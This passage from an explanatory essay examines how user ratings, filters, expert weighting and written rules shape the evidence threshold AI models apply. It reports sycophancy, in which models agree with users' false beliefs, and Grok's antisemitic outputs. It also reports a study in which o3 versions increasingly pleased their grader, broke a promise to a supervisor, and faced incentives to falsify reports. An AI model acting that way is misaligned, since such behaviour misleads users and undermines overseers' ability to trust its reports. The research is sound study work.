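The wording made such replies likely because the request was for claims that were true but had a bad reputation, and people who hold fringe beliefs generally think theirs fit that description. DeepMind's rule for Sparrow had used reputation in the opposite way, barring claims that people commonly consider conspiracy theories, but reputation is a poor substitute for evidence in both cases.

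A developer can check the replies it receives, but the share of accepted claims that are false depends on how many of the replies were true to begin with. Suppose one reply in five is true, and a check accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. About 31 per cent of the accepted claims will be false. If half the replies are true, the same check produces a set that is only 10 per cent false. Musk's plan used Grok to find errors, so any false claim it accepted as fact could have gone back into its training.

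It is not known whether any of this happened. xAI did not immediately answer Axios's request for comment, and no public record shows which replies, if any, the company used in training. Grok's answers did change over the following weeks, but the evidence points to a different cause.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests with 41 political questions from a survey organisation. The newspaper recreated Grok's earlier behaviour by giving it the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right and about a third to the left.

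Grok's business version, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If training on the replies had pushed Grok's politics to the right, that version should probably have shown it too. But the tests covered general political questions, not the claims people had sent in, and they can't rule out a smaller effect or later use of the replies.

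In early July, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Such an instruction can change the standard of proof for every user at once, without ratings or retraining.

Users' posts can also affect a model's answers without being used in training. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X. xAI traced this to outdated instructions, live for 16 hours, that had changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts, even extremist ones, and that xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. If xAI's account is right, users' views shaped Grok's answers through the posts it was reading.

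xAI does say that it learns from users. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it credited the millions of people on X with helping it find where training could be improved. That could mean anything from staff reading complaints to automated use of ratings. The public call is therefore good evidence of what people send in when a developer asks for contested claims, but not of what those claims do to a model.

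Fringe beliefs can also raise the standard of proof for well-established facts. In May 2025, before the call, Grok expressed doubt that about six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, saying it had not seen primary evidence and that numbers can be manipulated. Czopek describes this as unfounded Holocaust denialism. A test that counted only endorsements of fringe claims could miss this response, because Grok did not assert a different figure.

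### Settled facts and other people's motives

Believers in any one fringe claim are rare overall but overrepresented in conversations about it. If 1 per cent of users believe a claim and ask about it 50 times as often as other users, they account for about 34 per cent of the conversations about it. In the earlier invented example, endorsing a doubtful claim raised the average rating once more than 25 per cent of users wanted validation. A belief held by 1 per cent of users could therefore exceed that threshold on its own topic, even if it hardly affected the average rating across all topics.

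Shapira and colleagues showed that training changes a model's firm answers much less than its uncertain ones. The model's existing knowledge therefore limits the effect of believers' ratings, which are unlikely to make an assistant tell someone who asks with no prior context that HIV is harmless.

A model that answers firmly at the start of a conversation may be less firm after 50 messages. It responds to everything said so far, including its own earlier concessions, and Claude sometimes dropped its caution about medical claims when users kept pushing. If the model's answers are less firm by then, a modest reward for agreement could change them much more than it would change the answer to the opening question. None of these studies measured how training on ratings changes answers late in a conversation, and a test made up of single questions would not detect that effect.

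Answers about other people's motives are more vulnerable to this kind of feedback from the start. In *Who's in Charge?*, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what a third person thinks or feels. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emoji and the timing of text messages as proof that somebody was in love with the user. It often put percentages on outcomes nobody could know. Like fringe beliefs, these claims are asserted on too little evidence, though most aren't fringe beliefs themselves, since no body of experts has studied whether a particular colleague is in love.

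Suppose a user says that her manager has stopped greeting her and asks whether he is trying to force her out. The model has only her account, and no reference work can settle the question. It might be about equally likely to answer "yes" or "there could be several explanations", and a reward for agreement has the most effect in such close cases. A paid rater can't check the answer either, and the manager, who could correct it, doesn't rate it. The user may never learn the truth, and if she resigns, she may go on believing that the assistant was right.

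The usual tests of truthfulness would miss a lower standard of proof here because they require questions with known answers. A developer could instead describe the same quarrel from each side, with each person claiming the other started it, and count how often the assistant agrees with both.

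## How ratings can be filtered and weighted

A developer that distrusts some of its ratings can drop them, give them less weight or correct the reward they produce. To do this, it must compare them with something else, such as other people's ratings, the model's own predictions, an expert's verdict or a published source. Each of these introduces its own standard of proof.

### Reliability estimated from agreement

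One widely used method comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in this situation. The method starts with estimates of the true answers, uses them to calculate how often each observer is right, and then uses those figures to improve the estimates. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing much.

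Suppose three raters, Ann, Ben and Cath, each mark the same 100 answers as well supported or not.

| Verdicts | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 60 |
| Ann disagrees with the other two | 5 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 10 |
| Cath disagrees with the other two | 25 |

If the majority is always right, Ann is right 95 per cent of the time, Ben 90 and Cath 75. The simplest version of the method assumes that supported and unsupported answers are equally common. Each verdict from a rater with accuracy $p$ then multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$, which is 19 for Ann, 9 for Ben and 3 for Cath. When Ann disagrees with the other two, the odds that she is right are 19 to 27 (9 × 3), a 41 per cent chance.

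Ann therefore gets partial credit for those five answers, which raises her estimated accuracy and lowers the others'. After many rounds, the estimates settle at about 98 per cent for Ann, 86 for Ben and 71 for Cath. When Ann disagrees with both of the others, she now has a 79 per cent chance of being right, so the method uses her answer instead of theirs.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the full version, which corrects for a rater's criterion by estimating separate error rates for supported and unsupported answers. The lenient model from the opening section affirmed 93 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones, so a yes from it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.9. The strict model affirmed 50 per cent of true claims and 7 per cent of false ones, so a yes from it multiplies the odds by about 7. The result is a probability,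 and the developer still has to decide how high it must be before an answer counts as supported.

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". Ann can outvote two other raters only because she usually agrees with them. The method also assumes that, for any given true answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the method's key assumption. If Ann and Ben share a mistaken belief, the method counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

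Filtering can remove the ratings of a minority who are right. In the early 1980s most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, argued that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was a major cause, but many in their field did not believe them. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize.

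If an assistant were trained in 1985, Ann and Ben might accept the standard view of ulcers while Cath had read Warren and Marshall. If the 25 answers on which she alone disagreed were all about ulcers, the method would put her chance of being right on each at less than 1 per cent. The counts would be the same if Cath were wrong about ulcers, so recalculating from them could not reveal the method's mistake.

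The evidence was still thin in 1985, and an assistant that required strong evidence could reasonably have declined to say that bacteria cause ulcers. But Cath may simply have preferred answers that mentioned the new findings and called them unproven. A filter that discards her ratings also removes that preference from the training data, and the assistant learns to leave the findings out.

An extension called GLAD also estimates how hard each question is, so dissenting on a hard question lowers a rater's estimated ability less. It sets the chance of a correct verdict at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the question is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98 per cent of the time when β is 2 but only 60 per cent when β is 0.2. This helps dissenters on questions that visibly divide people, but it does little for Cath if nearly everyone else gives the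 same wrong answer, because the question then looks easy.

### Shared mistakes among AI judges

Shared errors also matter when language models supply the comparisons. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

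$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

On one dataset, the correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7 per cent of verdicts right, slightly below the 72.0 per cent for a plain majority vote.

More accurate judges can be more alike in their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

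Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the mistakes judges share and choose a voting method. When they applied such a selector to eight datasets about factual accuracy, it chose plain majority voting every time. A trusted set can expose an error that all the judges share only if the people who labelled it don't share that error.

*REALM* (2026) estimates reliability during training, without knowing which raters are experts. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and gives each rater an expertise value $e$. With two possible labels, the probability of a given label is

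$$e \times (\text{model's probability}) + (1-e)\times\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A rater who often chooses labels to which the model assigns a low probability gets a low value and has less effect on training. The formula has no separate term for raters who judge evidence carefully but by a different standard, so their disagreement can look like guessing.

### Careless and hostile users

Dawid and Skene's method works best when several people judge the same answers. Users of an assistant mostly ask their own questions, and nobody else rates the reply. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest a check for side-by-side comparisons. The developer takes one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then sees how often each user prefers the stronger one. If attentive users prefer it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

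$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

With μ at 0.74, an attentive user should choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user clicking at random in about 25. In one test with simulated users, Cai and Li removed the least attentive fifth. A model trained on the remaining users' ratings beat the original model 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a model trained on all the ratings.

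This filter favours people who share the developer's view of which model is better. Suppose the stronger model hedges more, and a careful user likes its reasoning but dislikes its hedges. If she chooses it half the time, she looks like someone clicking at random, and the filter removes her dislike of hedges from the data. If the stronger model is more assertive, the filter removes cautious users instead. The simulation couldn't reveal this because its attentive users all followed the same reward model.

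Hostile users are harder to identify because they may click very consistently. Researchers at Meta studied them just after the company released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the public. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which half of the simulated users were honest "helpers" and half were trolls. The users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from their labels.

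To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with users' labels on the rest. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, or start by removing every user whose labels disagreed too often. The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, while "gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and always labelled them safe.

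| Filter | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll examples, using the known answers | 8% | 5% |

Filtering by a user's whole record helped identify ordinary trolls but made results worse with gaslight trolls. Gaslight trolls more closely resemble an organised group that keeps asking an assistant about one false claim and approves every answer that affirms it.

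These filters detect disagreement rather than hostility. A sincere believer in a fringe claim, a troll and a doctor who is ahead of her profession can all disagree with the predictions at the same rate. Developers have good reason to filter, since crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of people's messages in a sample of BlenderBot 3 conversations as poor quality. But removing a user for disagreement on one subject also removes her ratings on all others.

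### Agreement across opposed viewpoints

Approval can be more informative when it comes from people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections described earlier, uses this idea to decide which notes to show. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the original algorithm, which takes its name from an earlier version of the programme. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

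$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generously this user rates, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's, $f_n$. It raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The algorithm works out these numbers from the pattern of ratings, so users don't have to state their politics.

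The algorithm chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the squares of $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$, but only 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoint numbers. The algorithm therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

Suppose the baseline, $\mu + i_u$, is 0.5 for everyone, and all users have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. If only users on the +1 side rate a note, and all of them call it helpful, their ratings are 0.5 above the baseline. Because the penalty on $i_n$ is five times as heavy, the best fit attributes about five sixths of that difference to viewpoint, leaving the note's own score, $i_n$, at only about 0.08. If users on the −1 side also rate the note and call it unhelpful, its score falls to zero.

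If both sides rate the note helpful, viewpoint can't explain the approval, because any value of $f_n$ that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other. The note then scores above 0.4. In the 2022 version, Community Notes showed a note to the public if it scored 0.40 or more and labelled it unhelpful if it scored −0.08 or less.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the results on Twitter users outside the programme. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41 per cent less likely than others to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by a supermajority vote. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction for the algorithm's notes was 26 per cent. Both surveys showed that the notes persuaded people, but neither measured how many of the notes were accurate.

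The method sets a demanding standard for claims that divide people by viewpoint. A correction that one side refuses to accept gets a low score however strong the evidence, while a mistake that both sides share can get a high one. The original algorithm also measured viewpoint along a single dimension. If belief in magnesium is equally common at both ends of it, approval from believers looks like agreement between opponents, and an answer that endorses magnesium without qualification could score well.

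### How auditing raters changes their ratings

Community Notes' 2022 algorithm also filtered raters, counting a person's ratings in the final calculation only if at least 66 per cent of their eligible early ratings matched the provisional verdicts. This rule and a similar one for people who wrote notes removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. In September 2022 the platform also began to tie the right to write notes to how often a person's ratings matched the eventual outcome.

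Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that ratings moved towards the majority after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Posts on controversial topics received fewer notes than other posts.

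The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, meaning that people rate as they expect the majority to rate. It could also mean that people became fairer to notes from the other side. Elon Musk bought the company that October, which may have changed who took part and how. People who were already rating before the change moved further than those who joined after it, which supports the researchers' view. If that view is right, people stop giving dissenting ratings, so those ratings never reach the filter.

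Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are more predictable once the algorithm has allowed for their viewpoint and generosity. If one person's ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 and another's by 0.2, the first person gets four times the weight. Consistent dissenters keep their influence, as Cath would if she rated ulcer answers consistently, but so does someone who consistently rejects every note in favour of vaccines. The method predicted new ratings better than the platform's own method, but predicting ratings is not the same as identifying true claims.

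### Training on cross-viewpoint ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using such ratings to train AI models that write notes. Several of these researchers work on Community Notes at X. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a note, and the note's score, $i_n$, calculated from those predictions, would be the reward. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appeared.

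If a high score required approval from both believers and opponents, a model would gain less from telling believers what they want to hear than it does with ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, an assistant answers people one at a time, so a developer would have to predict how people other than the user would rate each answer.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, and to assemble seemingly solid evidence for nearly any claim. It might also settle on bland, inoffensive wording, so they suggest adding a reward for novelty. They propose this training but don't run an experiment, so their work doesn't show whether the resulting notes would be more accurate.

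### More weight for experts

Giving experts more weight can reverse the outcome of a comparison. Suppose 900 lay raters and 100 pharmacologists choose between two answers to a question about a supplement, one a flat yes and the other hedged. Seventy per cent of the lay raters and 20 per cent of the pharmacologists choose the flat yes. With equal weights, it gets 65 per cent of the vote. If each pharmacologist's vote counts ten times, it gets about 44 per cent, and any weight above six gives the hedged answer a majority.

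The developer still has to find the right weight for each subject. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) do this by testing which ratings help a reward model agree with a small set of trusted comparisons. The ratings were 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or automatic checks.

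All ratings start with a weight of 1. The researchers train a reward model on them, measure its errors on the trusted set, and calculate how a small change in each rating's weight would have changed those errors. They then raise the weights of the ratings that helped, lower the others, and train again.

On separate test comparisons, the reward model's average loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557, where lower is better and random guessing would give 0.693. This means the typical probability it gave to the correct choice rose from about 52 to 57 per cent. The model was still far from reliable, but it improved without any new ratings from users.

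A simpler version calculates each weight from the text of the question and its two answers. It worked about as well, and the researchers could also apply it to ratings it had not been trained on and to larger reward models. It weights kinds of comparison rather than people, so a developer could use it without knowing who the experts are. In a separate experiment, Driss and colleagues added ratings that Arena suspected came from bots or hostile users. The method gave these ratings less weight and restored the reward model's performance in almost all cases.

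With this approach, the people who label the trusted set decide the standard of proof. A set labelled by physicians who count only controlled trials would lower the weight of comparisons that favour personal testimony. Keeping only one verdict for each question would also hide the physicians' disagreements. A set labelled by ulcer specialists in 1985 would have trained the reward model to discount ratings from people who took seriously Warren and Marshall's claim that bacteria cause ulcers.

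The ulcer case is harder for expert weighting than for a poll of the public, because the experts were mistaken. Evidence changed their minds, including trials in which antibiotics kept ulcers from returning. A developer can allow for such changes by having the trusted set relabelled as new studies appear. Relabelling is more practical for a few thousand comparisons than for 155,577, but the assistant would still favour the old view between updates.

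### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues, whose theory explains when training makes a model agree more with users' mistakes, propose subtracting a penalty from answers that do so:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ applies only to prompts marked as containing such a belief. It is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than in the base model.

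If all agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher than all corrections, λ is 0.5. In the earlier example, strong training on that gap raised agreement from 30 to 76 per cent, but with the penalty agreement stays at 30 per cent. Ratings still influence which of several corrections the model prefers, because the penalty doesn't change the differences between their scores.

When scores vary within each group, the penalty depends on how strong the training is. With a tilt strength of $t$, it is

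$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\text{average of } e^{tr} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{tr} \text{ over corrections}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The earlier example of polite and grovelling answers shows why a simple average isn't enough. Agreeing answers scored slightly lower than corrections on average, which would suggest that no penalty was needed. But the formula gives a penalty of 0.63 at a tilt strength of 1 and 0.79 at 4.

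The penalty preserves the base model's standard, good or bad. If the base model accepted a false belief 30 per cent of the time, the trained model would too. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single value for all of them. This keeps agreement steady on average, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

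Penalizing an assistant for agreeing with false beliefs requires someone to decide in advance which beliefs are false. This is easy for the claim that the earth is flat, but not for the claim that magnesium improves sleep. If developers had marked the bacterial theory of ulcers as false in 1985, the penalty would have stopped training from making the assistant more likely to agree with the theory, even if many raters had come to accept it.

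Agreement is also difficult to detect, because an answer can support a belief through the facts it selects without saying that the user is right. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in the answer chosen from several candidates. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their own, smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of training on ratings.

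### Checking claims against sources

Ratings would have less effect on the standard of proof if developers used them to judge only style and usefulness. A developer could split each answer into factual claims, check each claim against sources, and use ratings to choose only among answers whose claims are supported. If the developer instead added an accuracy score to a popularity score, a high popularity score could make up for a false claim.

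The check must cover how strongly an answer states a claim as well as what the claim is about. If a source says that magnesium "may help" some people and the checker accepts both "may help" and "helps", users' ratings will still decide between the two, and the unhedged wording could win for the same reasons as before.

A strict check, which rejects an answer if any claim fails, can also discourage detail. If the check accepts 95 per cent of true claims and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten true claims has about a 60 per cent chance of passing, while one with two has about a 90 per cent chance. A model trained on this reward would learn to say less, and might leave out the explanation of why the evidence is uncertain.

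Whoever chooses a checker's sources decides what counts as evidence. This matters because people on the left and right may trust different sources, judging by the Community Notes ratings. In 1985, a checker that relied on textbooks would have rejected the bacterial theory. One that also used new trials could have changed its verdict as they appeared, without waiting for most raters to change theirs.

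DeepMind's Sparrow used a limited form of this approach, in which raters judged whether a short passage supported an answer. But its reward also included raters' general preferences, so an answer could still be accepted if the passage did not support it. Li and colleagues list automated source checking as future research for note-writing models.

### What developers say they do

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct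 feedback.

These changes address specific failures in the April launch, but the account contains no figures on whether the new process reduces agreement with false claims. It also includes no statement that OpenAI stopped using thumbs data as a reward, and no description of how OpenAI filters those ratings.

Long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. It may fall when users tire of flattery or when bad advice has consequences. But someone who takes magnesium for two years and credits it with better sleep may stay satisfied whether or not it had any effect. When users can't check a claim, asking them again later may only record the same belief twice.

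Anthropic's 2022 account of its paid raters gives another reason for not filtering them by agreement, although the researchers did ban a few for very poor work. Coyne quotes the researchers as hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, though this was not a measured result.

Google DeepMind's account of Sparrow likewise covers paid raters and does not describe a filter for the clicks of Gemini users.

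Meta has published measurements of how training on heart reactions affected its chatbot. Ju and colleagues also measured the effects of their troll filters, though they used a small safety classifier and saved conversations. Neither study shows which filters Meta's current assistant uses.

xAI credited X's users with helping to improve Grok's training, without explaining whether their ratings enter the reward or how it treats ratings from people who approve of false claims.

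A developer could test whether a filter changes the standard of proof by training two copies of a model on the same ratings, one with the filter and one without, and asking both about the same true, false and unsettled claims. If the developer counted only the false claims each copy endorsed, a filter that just made the model endorse fewer claims of every kind would look successful.

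## Written rules, public consultation and who may set the standard

Instead of inferring a standard of proof from ratings, a developer can write one down and have a language model grade answers against the text, as Anthropic did in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. If the developer publishes its rules, anyone can read them and object, which nobody can do when the standard is implicit in users' ratings. But someone still has to choose the rules, and the model has to interpret them.

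### What the rules for ChatGPT and Claude require

OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT in the *Model Spec* (2025), which pairs principles with examples of good and bad replies. Claude's are in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company calls the final authority on its vision for the model. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) describes the constitution as a move away from a simple list of rules. Anthropic instead asks Claude to use judgement, including where people disagree about morality.

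The table compares the January 2026 constitution with the October 2025 Model Spec. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Rely on reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support | Follow the evidence where it leads, and show neither more nor less confidence than it warrants |
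| Expert consensus | Mention it, as in a sample reply about the shape of the Earth | Be willing to disagree with experts when seeking the truth requires it |
| Contested questions | Describe the significant views, giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support | Offer balanced information where informed people disagree over values or ambiguous evidence |
| False balance | Answer plainly where no valid opposing view exists | State clear evidence plainly, even if some people won't welcome it |

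OpenAI's rule on contested questions uses two measures, acceptance and evidential support, but doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. In 1985, for example, an assistant that followed acceptance would have barely mentioned the bacterial theory of ulcers, even though the evidence justified giving it more space.

OpenAI also comes close to stating a threshold that depends on the consequences of error. It says the assistant should express uncertainty when this would, or should, change what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Fein and colleagues proposed the same order but left out giving no answer.

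To train a model on this ranking, a developer has to assign points to each outcome. Suppose the five outcomes earn 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and an answer has probability $p$ of being right. A confident answer then earns $4p-2$ on average, and a hedged one earns $2p-1$. The confident answer scores best when $p$ is above 0.5, and giving no answer scores best when it is below, so hedging never scores higher than both alternatives. If the outcomes earn 4, 3, 0, −3 and −10 instead, hedging scores best whenever $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.875. Both scales follow OpenAI's ranking, but the first would give a model no incentive to hedge.

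### Both sets of rules applied to magnesium

Suppose a user who has already bought magnesium tablets asks whether they will help her sleep. The few trials are small, and their results conflict. Fifty people in an online forum insist that the tablets work. A professional body has reviewed the trials and called the evidence insufficient. The model estimates a 60 per cent chance that magnesium works.

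Both companies' rules discourage a flat yes and a refusal to discuss the subject. A good answer would tell the user that magnesium may help some people and that the trials conflict. The answer should not change because she has already bought the tablets. OpenAI wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, and both companies rule out white lies. OpenAI's concern with the consequences of mistakes would also support a warning for people with kidney disease.

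The rules leave the exact wording open. "May help" and "probably helps" are both defensible when the probability is 60 per cent, but many readers will take the second as a recommendation. A percentage would be clearer, but OpenAI tells the assistant not to give one unless the user or developer asks.

The rules also do not specify how much weight to give the forum testimony. A grader could exclude it as unreliable or count it as weak evidence that some people benefit, so two careful graders could apply the same document and prefer different answers. The two companies might also treat the professional body's verdict differently. OpenAI's emphasis on reliable sources favours leading with that verdict, while Anthropic gives Claude more room to explain why the trials could justify a more hopeful reading.

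### How a grader applies a written rule

In Constitutional AI, the grader receives a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. A reward model then learns from these choices as it would from a rater's. Coyne points out that the grader's reading of a principle draws on the text it was first trained on. If that text mostly treats health agencies as reliable and patient forums as unreliable, the grader will probably do the same, though nobody wrote this into the principle.

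The grader must also be able to estimate how well the evidence supports a view, or it can't tell whether an answer gives that view the right amount of attention. A grader that overestimates the evidence for magnesium would mark down an accurately hedged answer as too cautious. Kohli found that models share many of their mistakes, so using several graders helps less than one might expect.

Developers also use written rules to test their models. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced evaluations that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in its published reports on its models.

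### When a model learns to please its grader

A model trained against written rules could learn to follow the rules or to give whatever answer the grader rewards. Its behaviour would look the same either way as long as the grader applied the rules correctly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models had learned about the grader's preferences.

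The researchers used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, while another's described the reverse. If each copy adopts the style that its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

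The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In earlier attempts, the researchers had described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that other parties shared it. A change in style could then have been an attempt to please users.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. This happened whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training.

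The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing tasks and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want tasks completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

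| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards task completion | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The gap was also much larger in the late version in a test with an incentive to falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues had checked their method on three models, each deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect this model had not learned its role well. The o3 results also come from versions without safety training, so they don't describe the assistant the public used.

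None of these tests measured how much evidence a model needs before it asserts something, but the same problem could arise there. Suppose a rule asks for claims in proportion to the evidence, and the grader gives high marks to any answer with three citations. A model that follows the grader will supply three citations, even if they don't support the claim. It might also hedge more carefully when a prompt resembles a test. A good score on a company's own evaluation would then be weak evidence of the standard of proof the model applies in ordinary conversations.

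### Two public consultations

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, income and region, took part. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

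Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of this public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written, and it emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's version, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

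One of the public's principles concerned evidence indirectly, by favouring balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation. A grader that applied this literally to the shape of the Earth would reward the false balance that OpenAI and Anthropic now reject. Participants voted on general rules of behaviour, not on how probable a claim should be before a chatbot asserts it.

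OpenAI calls its public consultations collective alignment. In early pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules, though OpenAI acknowledged that the results did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to questions on which people's values might differ, and to explain their choices. OpenAI found that the rankings broadly agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some of the Spec's wording where they did not.

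OpenAI's release notes for September 2025 mention several improvements based on this input, but no change in how much evidence a claim needs. Participants' own standards of proof could have affected which answers they ranked highest. But as with paid raters, a ranking doesn't show whether someone disliked an answer's claims, its tone or its values.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that people's judgements can play in training, and each gives a different reason for a developer to give way when raters or members of the public disagree with it.

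| Role | Whom to choose | How to handle a disagreement about a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who are likely to decide as the developer would | Overrule anyone who departs from the developer's view |
| Supplying evidence | People with relevant knowledge | Work out who is more likely to be right |
| Holding authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Use a fair procedure, such as a majority vote, which decides what the assistant does but doesn't prove the fact |

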